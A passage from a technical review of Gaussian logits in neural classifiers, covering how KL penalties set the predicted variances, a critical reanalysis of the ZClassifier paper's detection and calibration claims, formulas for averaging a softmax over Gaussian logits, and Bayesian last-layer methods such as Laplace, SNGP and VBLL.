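The average of p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when p is 0.5 in every draw. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.01. The table shows the best variance in each case:

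| λ | Undecided, E[p(1 − p)] = 0.25 | Confident, E[p(1 − p)] = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.976 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.500 |

The variance is lower where the model is undecided, which is the reverse of what a user would want. With a weak KL term the difference is large, so anyone who treated high variance as high uncertainty would send the wrong photographs to a human. With λ = 10 the variance stays between 0.976 and 1, so it hardly distinguishes one photograph from another.

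The loss of the average is only slightly better. Its derivative with respect to a variance can be positive, or negative when the drawn logits favour the wrong class. The second-derivative argument from the previous section applies at any variance, not only near zero, and shows that the derivative lies between −1/2 and 1/16. The best value of 1/σ² therefore lies between 1 − 1/λ and 1 + 1/(8λ). At λ = 10, this confines the variance to between 0.988 and 1.11. Variances near the upper end occur only on inputs the network gets confidently wrong, and few of those remain once it has fitted its training set.

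When the predictive probabilities match the label proportions, this loss has zero gradient with respect to the variance, so the KL term sets the variance to 1, whether the labels at that input are unanimous or evenly split.

### Choosing among variances that fit equally well

When λ is very small, the predictive probabilities follow the labels, and the KL term selects the mean and variance setting nearest the reference among all those that give these probabilities. For two classes with standard normal references, under the sigmoid approximation used earlier, the best variance for each logit is 1/(1 + πa²/16), where a is the log-odds of the predictive probability. This variance is 1 for a prediction of 50 per cent, 0.56 for 88 per cent and 0.19 for 99 per cent.

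These variances are a function of the predictive probability and hold no other information. For example, the 0.56 can be calculated from the 88 per cent. The variances do move in the right direction, so a plot of them against accuracy would look encouraging, but it would show nothing that the predictive probabilities don't already show.

The same limit applies for any λ and for both losses, if the network can set the mean and variance freely at each input. The KL term contains no data beyond, at most, the label itself, so training still doesn't favor different variances for two inputs with the same label proportions. The KL term can keep the scale of the distribution bounded and can select one distribution when several fit the labels equally well. It can't add the information that a second label or an unfamiliar training image would provide.

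A real network doesn't set each input's variance freely, so its variances on new inputs may differ from these solutions. Any useful signal in those variances comes from how the network generalises, and researchers have to test for it.

### What the penalty achieves in experiments

The clearest measurement of a KL term's effect comes from face recognition. Chang and colleagues trained a network on 3.6 million photographs of about 80,000 people. It predicts a mean and a variance for each of 512 features, draws a random value for each feature, and classifies the person from the draws. The Gaussian therefore sits one layer below the logits, but the pressure is the same, since noise in the features makes the classification harder. They varied λ with a standard normal reference:

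| λ | Average σ | Correct identifications, MegaFace test (%) | True matches accepted, IJB-C test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variance | – | 97.11 | 75.32 |
| 0 | 0.26 | 97.13 | 64.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 97.30 | 88.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 95.07 | 87.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 85.73 | 40.23 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 63.90 | 1.77 |

The last column uses a threshold strict enough to accept only 0.001 per cent of non-matching pairs. Without the KL term, the standard deviation fell to about 0.26 and the network behaved much like an ordinary one. As λ grew, the standard deviation rose towards the reference value of 1, as the formulas predict. Only a narrow range of λ works well, and at λ = 1 the network is useless for strict matching. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the large variance given to every face. The KL term also pulls the means towards zero, which probably adds to the damage by leaving less signal for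 the same noise, and a single λ can't separate the two effects.

At the good settings they also found that the predicted variance grew as image quality fell, and that the network underfit the noisiest training photographs instead of overfitting them. This is the best evidence among these studies that a variance can carry a useful signal when a KL term keeps it from shrinking to zero. However, this evidence is about features, and the solutions above don't apply directly to features because a feature's variance affects the loss through the classifier's weights. Chang and colleagues also rescaled the features to a fixed length, so the noise mattered only relative to the size of the means.

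*Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) gives a second case, from a model that predicts how long people will watch a video. The model outputs a mixture of distributions, and some of the Gaussian components can shrink into spikes. With twelve components, 48 per cent had a standard deviation below 0.001. A KL term on the variances, with λ = 0.1, removed the spikes. With three or six components there were no spikes, so the authors conclude that the term matters mainly when a mixture has more components than it needs.

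### ZClassifier

*ZClassifier*, by Shim Soon Yong, makes the strongest claim for a KL term on logits, and nearly every step of it can be checked by calculation. The features come from one of two standard image networks, ResNet-18 or VGG-11. The reference distribution for each logit is a Gaussian with variance 1, centred at 1 for the labelled class and at 0 for every other class. Shim calls these centres prototypes. The loss is the cross-entropy of the mean logits plus λ times the KL divergence to this reference, with λ = 10.

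Shim detects unfamiliar images by using the KL value itself as the score, reasoning that a high value means a mismatch with what the network learned. Shim trained the network on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and random noise as the unfamiliar images. On SVHN, the ResNet version reached an AUROC of 0.9994, with no unfamiliar images classified as familiar at 95 per cent recall. The VGG version reached 0.8333. A network trained without the KL term scored 0.0122, and Shim concludes that it "fails to detect OOD entirely" because its logit distributions have collapsed.

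### An AUROC of 0.0122 is a good detector

An AUROC of 0.0122 is close to a perfectly reversed ranking, so changing the sign of the score gives 0.988. With the sign changed, the network without the KL term detected SVHN far better than the VGG network that had it.

The reversal is even clearer in a later version of the paper. On both kinds of random noise, the network without the KL term has an AUROC of 0.0000 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.3069. That area is 1 − log 2, or 0.3069, when a score ranks every member of one group below every member of another group of the same size. The two groups' scores therefore don't overlap at all, although Shim describes their logits as indistinguishable.

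The size of the logits can explain the reversal. Without the KL term, nothing limits their size, and they grow on familiar images. Unfamiliar images produce weaker activations, as Pearce and colleagues found for ordinary networks, and so smaller logits. The KL divergence from a standard normal grows with the size of the logits, so familiar images get the higher score.

The KL term was meant to reverse this, but the published loss doesn't explain how it would. That loss applies the cross-entropy only to the means, so it is lowest when the variance is 1 for every input. (If the code in fact used random draws, the best variance would lie between 0.976 and 1.) With the variance at 1, the divergence from a standard normal is half the sum of the squared mean logits. For a clear training photograph, the loss is lowest when this score is about 0.58. An image that shows no sign of any class and has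 every mean logit near 0.1 would score 0.05, so unfamiliar images should still tend to score lower. For SVHN to score higher, the network must have given those images larger mean logits or variances away from 1, and the training loss encourages neither. Perhaps the network does so anyway, by accident of how it generalises, or perhaps the two experiments used different sign conventions. The published results aren't enough to tell.

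The size of the logits is a respectable detector in its own right. Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, had already used a KL value as a score. Their network encodes an image as a Gaussian in three dimensions, and the score is the KL divergence between that Gaussian and a reference distribution, which they learned from the data as a mixture of 200 Gaussians. A high value means that the image's code is unlike the usual codes. They trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and compared the score with the entropy of an ordinary classifier. The values are AUROCs:

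| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary entropy | Entropy at temperature 100 | KL value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.732 | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| Clothing, mirrored | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.687 |
| Clothing, upside down | 0.856 | 0.921 | 0.897 |

The middle column is an ordinary network with its logits divided by 100 before the softmax. A Taylor expansion shows that at this high temperature, entropy ranks images by how far their logits spread around their own average. This spread is almost the same as the sum of squared mean logits, and it separates random noise and upside-down clothing better than the KL value does. So a KL score on logits can have a high AUROC without the variance contributing. The results also vary widely with the kind of unfamiliar image, from 0.69 to 0.98 for the same network and score. The KL value was worse than entropy at detecting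 the network's own errors (0.847 against 0.912).

Shim uses Bartlett's test to argue that the variances differ by class. A low p-value in this test is evidence that several groups have unequal spread. For several of the logits in the ResNet network, the p-value was below 0.05, which Shim interprets as confirmation of class-specific variances. For the ordinary softmax networks, the p-values were close to zero for every logit. This suggests that their logits had more unequal spread than the ResNet network's, though Shim interprets it as a sign of equal variances. The test also measures how logits vary across images, so it isn't evidence about the predicted variances.

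### The prototypes cap the confidence

The KL penalty's pull on the means has a larger effect than its pull on the variance. At the minimum of the published loss, the mean logit of class c is t_c + (t_c − p_c)/λ, where t_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and p_c is the softmax probability. With ten classes and λ = 10, the labelled class has a mean logit of about 1.08 and the rest are just below zero. The labelled class then has a softmax probability of 0.247, which the network can't increase without raising its loss, even on the clearest photograph. With a hundred classes, the probability is about 0.03.

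The prototypes turn classification into regression. If a share q_c of the labels at some input are class c, the average squared distance to the prototypes is smallest when the mean logit for class c equals q_c. The network therefore learns logits close to the class probabilities, and the softmax then flattens them. Since the reported accuracy is 84 per cent, an ECE computed from the softmax would be about 0.6, which is very poor. Shim claims improved calibration but reports no ECE.

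The paper supports its calibration claim with a different test, in which Shim added Gaussian noise to the logits and measured how quickly accuracy fell. At a noise standard deviation of 1.11, the ResNet network with the KL term kept 75 per cent accuracy, against 53 per cent for the softmax network and 54 per cent for the one without the KL term. This test measures how far apart the logits are relative to the noise. Multiplying a classifier's logits by ten would let it pass without changing any predictions, and would usually make its confidence worse calibrated.

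The noise test also casts doubt on whether the published loss produced the results. If the labelled class leads its nine rivals by only 1.08, then with noise of 1.11 on every logit it has the highest logit only about a third of the time. To keep 75 per cent accuracy, the lead would have to be roughly 3. The network may have used several copies of each class's logit, which the method allows, and averaging them would shrink the noise. Otherwise the trained network was far from the minimum of the published loss, and the calculations about confidence and variance don't describe the network that Shim tested.

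Reversing the KL divergence would have made the variance respond to disagreement between labels, much as it does in the Gaussian likelihood that Englesson and colleagues use. Measured from the prototype to the prediction, the divergence is ½[(1 + (μ − t)²)/σ² + log σ² − 1], and the best variance is 1 plus the average squared gap between the mean logit and its target. For a class that a share q of the labels support, this is 1 + q(1 − q), which is 1.25 when the labels are evenly split and 1 when they are unanimous, so the variance still depends only on the label proportions.

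### Do the versions agree?

*ZClassifier* appeared on 14 July 2025 and was revised on 17 July and again in August. The July revision's abstract gives a standard Gaussian as the reference, but its method section uses the prototypes. A figure caption describes the detection score as a divergence from a uniform distribution, while the August version describes it as a divergence from a standard normal. These are different scores, and the KL divergence of a Gaussian over logits from a uniform distribution on a bounded range is infinite.

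The August version lists a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 0.84 beside a macro recall, the average over classes of the share of images correctly identified, of 0.71. These can't both be right for the same predictions, because the test set has equal numbers of images in each class, so accuracy must equal macro recall. The two agree in the July revision, where the ResNet network's ten recalls average 0.839 and its accuracy is 0.84. The August version's new CIFAR-100 results contain a similar mismatch, and its limitations section still describes the evaluation as limited to CIFAR-10.

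These are deductions from the paper's formulas and tables, and running the code might explain some of them. No replication or published reply seems to exist. Until one does, the 0.9994 is weak evidence that the KL term gives logit variances any meaning, because the score behind it would work the same way with the variance fixed at 1.

The clustering in Shim's plots doesn't need a variance either. With the KL term, the logits of each class form tight, well-separated groups, and without it the groups overlap. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) analyses classifiers that penalise the size of the logits and have no variance. The penalty makes the logits gather around the corners of a simplex, which has one corner per class, all equally far apart. In the paper's model with Gaussian data, the penalty improves accuracy once the noise passes a threshold. An ablation that kept the penalty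 on the means but fixed every variance at 1 would show whether the variance in ZClassifier contributes anything, and it would take little compute.

### Floors, clipping, weight decay and temperature

Some programs skip the KL term and limit the variance directly, most simply with a floor like the small constant in *Gaussian Neural Networks*. If the loss pushes every variance down, as the average of the losses does, they all end up at the floor, which is a constant the programmer chose. Liang and colleagues instead put a floor on the average standard deviation over the wrong predictions in a training batch. A few very large values can satisfy it while the rest stay small.

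Clipping restricts the log-variance to a range, such as −10 to 10. Those limits keep the variance between 0.00005 and 22,000, which prevents numerical overflow but does little else. A hard clip also has zero derivative beyond its limits, so an output that falls outside the range gets no gradient from the loss to move it back.

Weight decay has a similar effect to a KL penalty. It pulls the variance head's weights towards zero, so the log-variance becomes a constant that doesn't depend on the features. If the decay also applies to the head's constant offset, the log-variance goes to 0 and the variance to 1, which is the variance of a standard normal reference. If the variance is computed with log(1 + eˣ) instead of the exponential, it goes to 0.69.

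Heteroscedastic classifiers don't use a KL term. The softmax temperature controls the scale of the noise instead, and researchers choose it on a validation set, as *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes. *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* learns the temperature from the training data along with the weights, which removed the need to tune it on datasets of up to 4 billion images and 30,000 classes. A temperature limits the noise without pulling every input's variance towards the same number. If a KL term were added, the temperature would only change the units of the variance. For example, dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 would turn a variance that the KL term holds at 1 into 0.01.

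## How are class probabilities computed from Gaussian logits?

The average of a softmax over Gaussian logits has no exact formula, so programs estimate it by sampling, approximate it with a formula, or replace the softmax with a function that is easier to average. For the photograph with mean logits of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 2, 1 and 1, formulas in current use give probabilities of cat ranging from 0.23 to 0.90.

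### Why the average has no simple formula

A softmax probability is a fraction. Its numerator, exp(z_c), averages to exp(μ_c + σ_c²/2) when z_c is Gaussian. The denominator depends on every class's logit, so the average of the fraction is an integral over all the logits that doesn't split into a separate integral for each class.

Averaging the softmax's numerator and denominator separately and then dividing can give inaccurate class probabilities. For the photograph, the exponents become 4, 1.5 and 0.5, and cat gets a probability of 0.899. Numerical integration gives 0.573 for cat, 0.295 for dog and 0.132 for fox. The plain softmax of the means gives cat 0.665, so including the variance should lower cat's probability, but this method raises it. A few draws with a very high cat logit dominate the average of exp(z), whereas no single draw can contribute a probability above one to the true average.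 If all the variances are equal, every exponent rises by the same amount and the variance has no effect on this method's result.

### What sampling costs

Sampling avoids these errors, but it is noisy. The cat probability has a standard deviation of 0.32 across draws, so an average over 10 draws is typically off by 0.10, over 100 draws by 0.03, and over 1,000 draws by 0.01.

If the distribution covers all the network's weights, each sample needs a new pass through the network. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* by carrying means and variances through the layers in a single pass, which takes two to three times as long as an ordinary one. They still sample at the final softmax but describe the extra computation as negligible.

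Published timings of the sampling step differ. Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020), in *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, needed 0.45 seconds to run a network over the CIFAR-10 test images and another 8.2 seconds to take 1,000 draws per image, so sampling took 95 per cent of the time. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* reports a share of 7 to 12 per cent for a similar network with the same numbers of classes and draws. A single draw took 4 to 11 per cent in those measurements, so most of the sampling time did not depend on the number of draws. The difference between the papers probably comes from how the sampling was programmed.

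Sampling takes more computation and memory as the number of classes grows. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 1,000 draws produce a million numbers per image. If the logits are correlated, the program must also store a covariance matrix, whose size grows with the square of the number of classes, and factorise it, which takes time proportional to the cube. Factorisation therefore takes 1,000 times as long with 10,000 classes as with 1,000. If the logits are independent, 1,000 draws take only 6 to 8 per cent of the running time, even for ImageNet.

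### The probit formula for two classes

The standard approximation for two classes, used in an earlier section without derivation, dates from around 1990. It replaces the sigmoid with the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function, Φ, which has almost the same S shape and is easy to average over a Gaussian.

Φ(y) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable Z falls below y. If y is also Gaussian, independent of Z, with mean m and variance s², the average of Φ(y) is the probability that Z − y is below zero. The difference Z − y is Gaussian with mean −m and variance 1 + s², so the average is exactly Φ(m / √(1 + s²)).

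To use this for the sigmoid, we stretch Φ until the two curves have the same slope at zero. The sigmoid's slope there is 1/4 and that of Φ(λy) is λ/√(2π), so λ² = π/8. Averaging the stretched curve and converting back to a sigmoid gives

average of sigmoid(y) ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πs²/8)).

Some programs use 3/π² instead of π/8. In the earlier example with m = 4 and s² = 7.64, this changes the estimate from 0.881 to 0.900. The true value is 0.888.

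The formula never moves a probability across one half, so with two classes the variance can change the confidence but not the decision. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives an example on classifying stars in which the variance hardly changes the probabilities either. Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, apply the formula at every pixel of an image to produce an uncertainty map without sampling.

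### The mean-field approximation

Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, extend the probit formula to any number of classes. They rewrite the softmax in terms of comparisons between pairs of classes:

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠k} exp(−(z_k − z_i))).

Each exponential exp(z_i − z_k) equals 1/sigmoid(z_k − z_i) − 1. The approximation replaces each sigmoid with its average from the probit formula, as though the pairs could be averaged one at a time. This leaves the same expression with the means in place of the logits and each difference divided by a temperature T. The simplest version uses only the variance of class k, with T = √(1 + πσ_k²/8). A second version replaces σ_k² with σ_k² + σ_i², and a third also subtracts twice the covariance of the two logits. The resulting probabilities don't quite sum to one, so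 the last step divides each by their total.

For the photograph, T is 1.60 for cat and 1.18 for dog and fox. The simplest version gives 0.548 for cat, 0.266 for dog and 0.114 for fox. Dividing each by their total gives 0.591, 0.286 and 0.123.

Another version appears in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) and, as printed, in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*. It divides each class's mean by that class's own T and applies the softmax once, which makes the result depend on the overall level of the logits. Adding 3 to every mean leaves the true probabilities unchanged, but under this formula it makes dog more probable than cat, 0.456 to 0.348, reversing their order. The two versions agree only when all the variances are equal.

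Lu and colleagues compared the approximation with sampling on practical tasks, such as telling handwritten digits from images of letters, but did not measure the error in the integral. The simplest version of the approximation had an AUROC of 0.969, against 0.935 for sampling with 20 draws and 0.962 with 500. They suggest that sampling needed more than 500 draws. They had also tuned two temperatures for the task on held-out data, so the better score may not mean that the integral was more accurate.

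### The Laplace bridge

Hobbhahn and colleagues approximate the whole distribution over probability vectors, and not only its average. They build on an observation by David MacKay (1998) that a Dirichlet distribution, rewritten in terms of logits, is roughly bell-shaped. Matching a Gaussian to its peak and curvature gives a formula from Dirichlet parameters to a Gaussian, and running it backwards gives the Laplace bridge:

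α_k = (1/σ_k²) × (1 − 2/C + exp(μ_k) Σ_l exp(−μ_l) / C²),

where C is the number of classes. The predicted probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the α's.

For the photograph, the parameters are 0.39 for cat, 0.79 for dog and 0.50 for fox, so the bridge makes dog the most likely class:

| Method | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical integration | 0.573 | 0.295 | 0.132 |
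| Four draws (first section) | 0.581 | 0.317 | 0.102 |
| Softmax of the means | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Averaging numerator and denominator separately | 0.899 | 0.074 | 0.027 |
| Mean field, one variance | 0.591 | 0.286 | 0.123 |
| Mean field, both variances | 0.534 | 0.307 | 0.159 |
| Laplace bridge | 0.233 | 0.469 | 0.298 |

The bridge is inaccurate because a Gaussian has more free parameters than a Dirichlet, so most Gaussians have no matching Dirichlet. If all the variances are equal, the factor 1/σ² cancels from the probabilities, and the variance affects only how widely the Dirichlet spreads. In one test case from the paper by Hobbhahn and colleagues, the logits have means of −1, 2 and −1 and a shared variance of 10, 1 or 0.1. The bridge gives the middle class a probability of 0.81 each time, while the true value is about 0.6 at variance 10 and 0.90 at variance 0.1.

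Their experiments were more favourable to the bridge. It detected unfamiliar images about as well as 1,000 draws did. On CIFAR-10 its average confidence was 96.6 per cent, close to the network's accuracy of 95.4 per cent, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its confidence was 59.0 per cent, well below the accuracy of 76.6 per cent. *laplax* (2025), the paper for a software library that offers several of these formulas, describes the bridge as often the best calibrated when variances are large. Later measurements by one of the bridge's authors contradict this, as the next part shows.

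A full Dirichlet is useful in itself. Hobbhahn and colleagues used it to return a list of labels whose length depends on how much the top classes' distributions overlap. On ImageNet, the lists averaged 1.7 labels and contained the right one 79.7 per cent of the time, while a single label was right 74.4 per cent of the time. Longer lists are more likely to contain the right label, so the method needs to be compared with lists of the same length from a plain softmax.

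### Replacing the softmax

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, by Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, changes the output function instead. They replace the softmax's exponential with Φ or the sigmoid and keep the division by the total. The average score of each class then has a formula, and they divide these averages by their total:

p_c ≈ Φ(μ_c / √(1 + σ_c²)) / Σ_k Φ(μ_k / √(1 + σ_k²)).

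The sigmoid version has sigmoid in place of Φ and πσ²/8 in place of σ². Both versions use the shortcut that failed for the exponential, but it works better here because every score lies between 0 and 1, so a rare draw can't dominate. The shortcut is exact if the total score is the same in every draw. The error of the sigmoid version has a proven bound with two parts. One part comes from the probit step and doesn't grow with the number of classes, and the other goes to zero as the total score stops varying.

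The shortcut can still be inaccurate when the total varies. Suppose the mean logits are 1 for cat and −1 and −2 for the other two classes, and only cat's logit has variance, equal to 3. Without the variance, Φ gives scores of 0.841, 0.159 and 0.023, so cat's probability is 0.823. With it, cat's average score falls to Φ(1/2) = 0.691, and the shortcut gives a probability of 0.792. Numerical integration gives 0.719, so the shortcut accounts for less than a third of the actual drop.

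The errors were much smaller on real networks. For a small vision transformer on ImageNet, the KL divergence between each approximation and an average over 10,000 draws was 0.0057 for Φ, 0.0064 for the sigmoid, 0.033 for mean field with a softmax and 1.79 for the Laplace bridge.

They tested the output functions with three sources of Gaussian logits. These were heteroscedastic classifiers (HET), a last-layer Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian on the final weights after training, and SNGP, which turns the last layer into an approximate Gaussian process. They used ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, tuned the settings separately for each combination, and repeated each run with five random seeds. For the Laplace networks on ImageNet, the ECE was:

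| Computation | Sigmoid | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | 0.0101 | 0.0114 |
| 10 draws | 0.0165 | 0.0112 |
| 100 draws | 0.0153 | 0.0115 |
| 1,000 draws | 0.0153 | 0.0118 |

For Φ, the differences are within the variation between seeds. For the sigmoid, the closed form is clearly better calibrated than the average of 1,000 draws. Sampling noise can't explain this gap, because 100 draws give the same result as 1,000. The closed form is further from the true average, and its error happens to improve calibration here.

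On CIFAR-10 with a softmax, the ECE was 0.010 with 1,000 draws, 0.012 with mean field and 0.593 with the Laplace bridge.

### How much of the gain comes from the variance?

The new output functions also change the training loss. Because each score lies between 0 and 1, the network can train on a separate yes-or-no question for each class, a loss called binary cross-entropy. Some researchers had already found that this loss improves ordinary classifiers, so a better result may have nothing to do with the variance. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better:

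| Network and source of variance | Softmax | Φ | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, no variance | 0.937 | 0.935 | 0.915 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer, Laplace | 0.820 | 0.796 | 0.795 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer, HET | 0.871 | 0.791 | 0.882 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer, SNGP | 0.867 | 0.770 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100, Laplace | 0.922 | 0.888 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-100, HET | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
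| CIFAR-100, SNGP | 0.972 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

The first row has no variance, so it shows the effect of the loss alone. Training with the sigmoid improves the likelihood by 0.022 there, while Φ makes no clear difference. Φ beats the softmax in all six rows with variance, and the sigmoid beats it in three. Φ may therefore benefit from the variance, but the tables can't show how much because they have no zero-variance rows for the vision transformer or CIFAR-100.

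Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig also tried the exponential with the shortcut on SNGP, after adding a penalty to keep the total score stable. SNGP gives every class the same variance, so the variance cancels and the prediction is the plain softmax of the means. The negative log-likelihood on ImageNet was still 0.866, against 0.937 for the ordinary ResNet-50 (lower is better), so the improvement must come from SNGP's other changes to the network and its training.

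The test on unfamiliar images gives a more direct estimate. It mixes ordinary ImageNet photographs with corrupted ones from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. At the mildest level, the best score for telling the two apart reached an AUROC of 0.639, where 0.5 is guessing. That score measures how much the probability vectors disagree with one another, and it is computed from a Dirichlet matched to the mean and spread of the sigmoid outputs. The entropy of the closed-form probabilities, which needs no information about disagreement, reached 0.635. The difference is larger than the variation between seeds but tiny in practice.

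### What the formulas leave out

Most of these formulas use the variance of each logit but ignore the covariances between logits. *Laplace Redux* (2021) points this out for both the probit approximation and the Laplace bridge, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also ignores the covariances when it uses the bridge.

Correlations between logits can affect the class probabilities as much as the variances do. Suppose two classes have logits with a variance of 4 each and means that differ by 2. If the logits are independent, their difference has a variance of 8, and the probit formula gives the leading class a probability of 0.728. If their correlation is 0.9, the difference has a variance of 0.8 and the probability is 0.851, close to the 0.881 that the softmax gives with no variance. Logits that rise and fall together rarely change order, but a formula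 that uses only the separate variances counts their shared movement as uncertainty.

The evidence on whether covariances matter in practice is mixed. In all the comparisons by Lu and colleagues, mean field with covariances scored the same as the simpler versions at detecting unfamiliar images. They suggest that the variances are much larger than the covariances on such images. For language models, *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which sampling with the full covariance gave more accurate and better calibrated predictions than either the probit formula or the Laplace bridge.

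Omitting the correlations also affects the comparison between output functions. The closed forms for Φ and the sigmoid can't use correlations, so Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig removed them from the softmax version of HET too, to give every version the same number of parameters. Earlier work found that modelling the correlations improved HET's results, so the softmax may have done worse in these tests than it would have with them.

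## What changes when the variance comes from the last layer's weights?

One label per input isn't enough to determine the variance that a variance head predicts for that input. A Bayesian last layer instead gets its variance from a distribution over the final layer's weights. Training narrows that distribution, so the variance should be large for inputs in regions with few training examples.

### From uncertain weights to uncertain logits

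The last layer computes each logit as w'φ, the sum of the features φ weighted by w. If the weights are Gaussian with mean w̄ and covariance matrix S, the logit is also Gaussian, with mean w̄'φ and variance φ'Sφ. With two features and uncorrelated weights, the variance is S₁φ₁² + S₂φ₂², where S₁ and S₂ are the variances of the two weights.

Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs computes a single logit, positive for cats, from two features. The first measures how cat-like the animal looks, and the second measures how much the picture looks like a drawing. The training set has 100 photographs and no drawings, so the second feature is always 0. The first feature is 1 on half of the photographs and −1 on the other half, and 92 of the 100 labels agree with it. Before training, each feature's weight has mean 0 and variance 1. Training moves the first weight's mean to about 2.2 and cuts its variance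 to 0.1, but doesn't change the second weight's mean or variance.

| Picture | Features | Logit mean | Logit variance | Probability of cat, ignoring the variance | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 1, 0 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.896 |
| Cat drawing | 1, 3 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 0.900 | 0.737 |
| Photograph, features ten times larger | 10, 0 | 22 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drawing, features ten times larger | 10, 30 | 22 | 910 | 1.000 | 0.762 |

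The last column uses the probit formula from the previous section. The last row relates to a proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks become fully confident when an input is scaled up far enough. Scaling up the features increases the logit's mean and standard deviation by the same factor, so the averaged probability for the drawing levels off at 0.762. For the photograph it levels off above 0.9999, so the protection against overconfidence is weak in directions that the training data covered well. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Kristiadi and colleagues that even this minimal Bayesian treatment measurably reduces the overconfidence of ReLU networks.

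A variance head has no such rule for the drawing. Suppose it computes the log-variance as a weighted sum of the same two features. The second feature was always 0 in training, so its weight gets no gradient from the loss and keeps its random starting value, shrunk by any weight decay. A weight of 0.5 would multiply the drawing's variance by 4.5, and a weight of −0.5 would multiply it by 0.22.

### Last-layer Laplace

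The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the weights after ordinary training. Weight decay is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the weights, as *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) explains, so the trained weights are the most probable ones given the data. They become the mean of the Gaussian, and the curvature of the loss around them determines its covariance. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves, the data constrain that weight tightly, and its variance is small.

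For one logit, the second derivative of the cross-entropy on a single example is p(1 − p)φφ', where p is the predicted probability. Adding up the examples and the prior gives

S⁻¹ = I/s + Σ p(1 − p)φφ',

where s is the prior variance and I is the identity matrix. In the example, p is about 0.9, so each photograph contributes 0.09 to the first weight and all 100 contribute 9. The prior contributes 1, and the variance is 1/10.

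In a direction with no training data, this variance is the prior variance, so doubling s doubles the drawing's variance. The researcher chooses s, much as they choose the reference variance in a KL term on logits. Cleaner labels make the variance larger, because when the labels always agree, we can tell that the weight is large but not how large. If all 100 labels agreed with the first feature, the weight would rise to about 3.4, p(1 − p) would fall to 0.03, and the variance would be 0.24 instead of 0.1.

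### SNGP

Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced the spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), in which the uncertainty depends on how far an input is from the training data. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (Fortuin, Collier and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works.

First, spectral normalisation limits the size of the weights in the hidden layers, which helps different inputs keep different features. The last layer then passes the features h through m random cosines, Φ = √(2/m)·cos(Wh + b), where the entries of W and b are random numbers that training never changes. The dot product of two inputs' Φ vectors is close to 1 if their features h are close together and close to 0 if they are far apart. A linear layer on top of Φ therefore approximates a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions that take similar values at similar inputs. Finally,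 the program computes a Laplace covariance for the weights on Φ during the last pass over the training data.

Far from the data, SNGP's mean logits return to zero and the probabilities become uniform. An ordinary linear layer can't do this because its mean logits keep growing as the features grow. The variance has a smaller effect. The squared length of Φ is about 1 and the prior variance is 1, so no logit variance can be much larger than 1. The difference between two independent logits therefore has a variance of at most about 2, so the probit formula divides the mean difference by at most 1.34. At a softmax temperature of 1, most of SNGP's loss of confidence on unfamiliar inputs must come from the means.

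### Variational Bayesian last layers

Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, learn the covariance during training instead of computing it afterwards. In their method, VBLL, each class k has weights with a mean w̄_k and a covariance S_k, and each logit also has a noise variance σ_k² that is the same for every input. The loss on one example with label y is

−w̄_y'φ + log Σ_k exp(w̄_k'φ + ½(φ'S_kφ + σ_k²)).

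This is an upper bound on the average of the losses, and the program can compute it without sampling logits. The bound averages exp(z) separately for each class, as the inaccurate shortcut in the previous section did, so for prediction VBLL samples the logits and averages the softmax. The VBLL library uses 20 samples by default.

The full training loss is the average of this bound over the T training examples, plus 1/T times three penalties. One is weight decay on the rest of the network, and another is a prior on the noise variances. The third is the KL divergence between the weight distribution and a Gaussian prior with variance s, which for each class is

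½[tr(S_k)/s + |w̄_k|²/s − log det S_k] + a constant.

Here tr(S_k) is the sum of the weight variances.

Unlike a KL term on logits, which applies to every input, this one applies once to the weights. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to S_k to zero shows the effect:

S_k⁻¹ = I/s + Σ p̃_k φφ',

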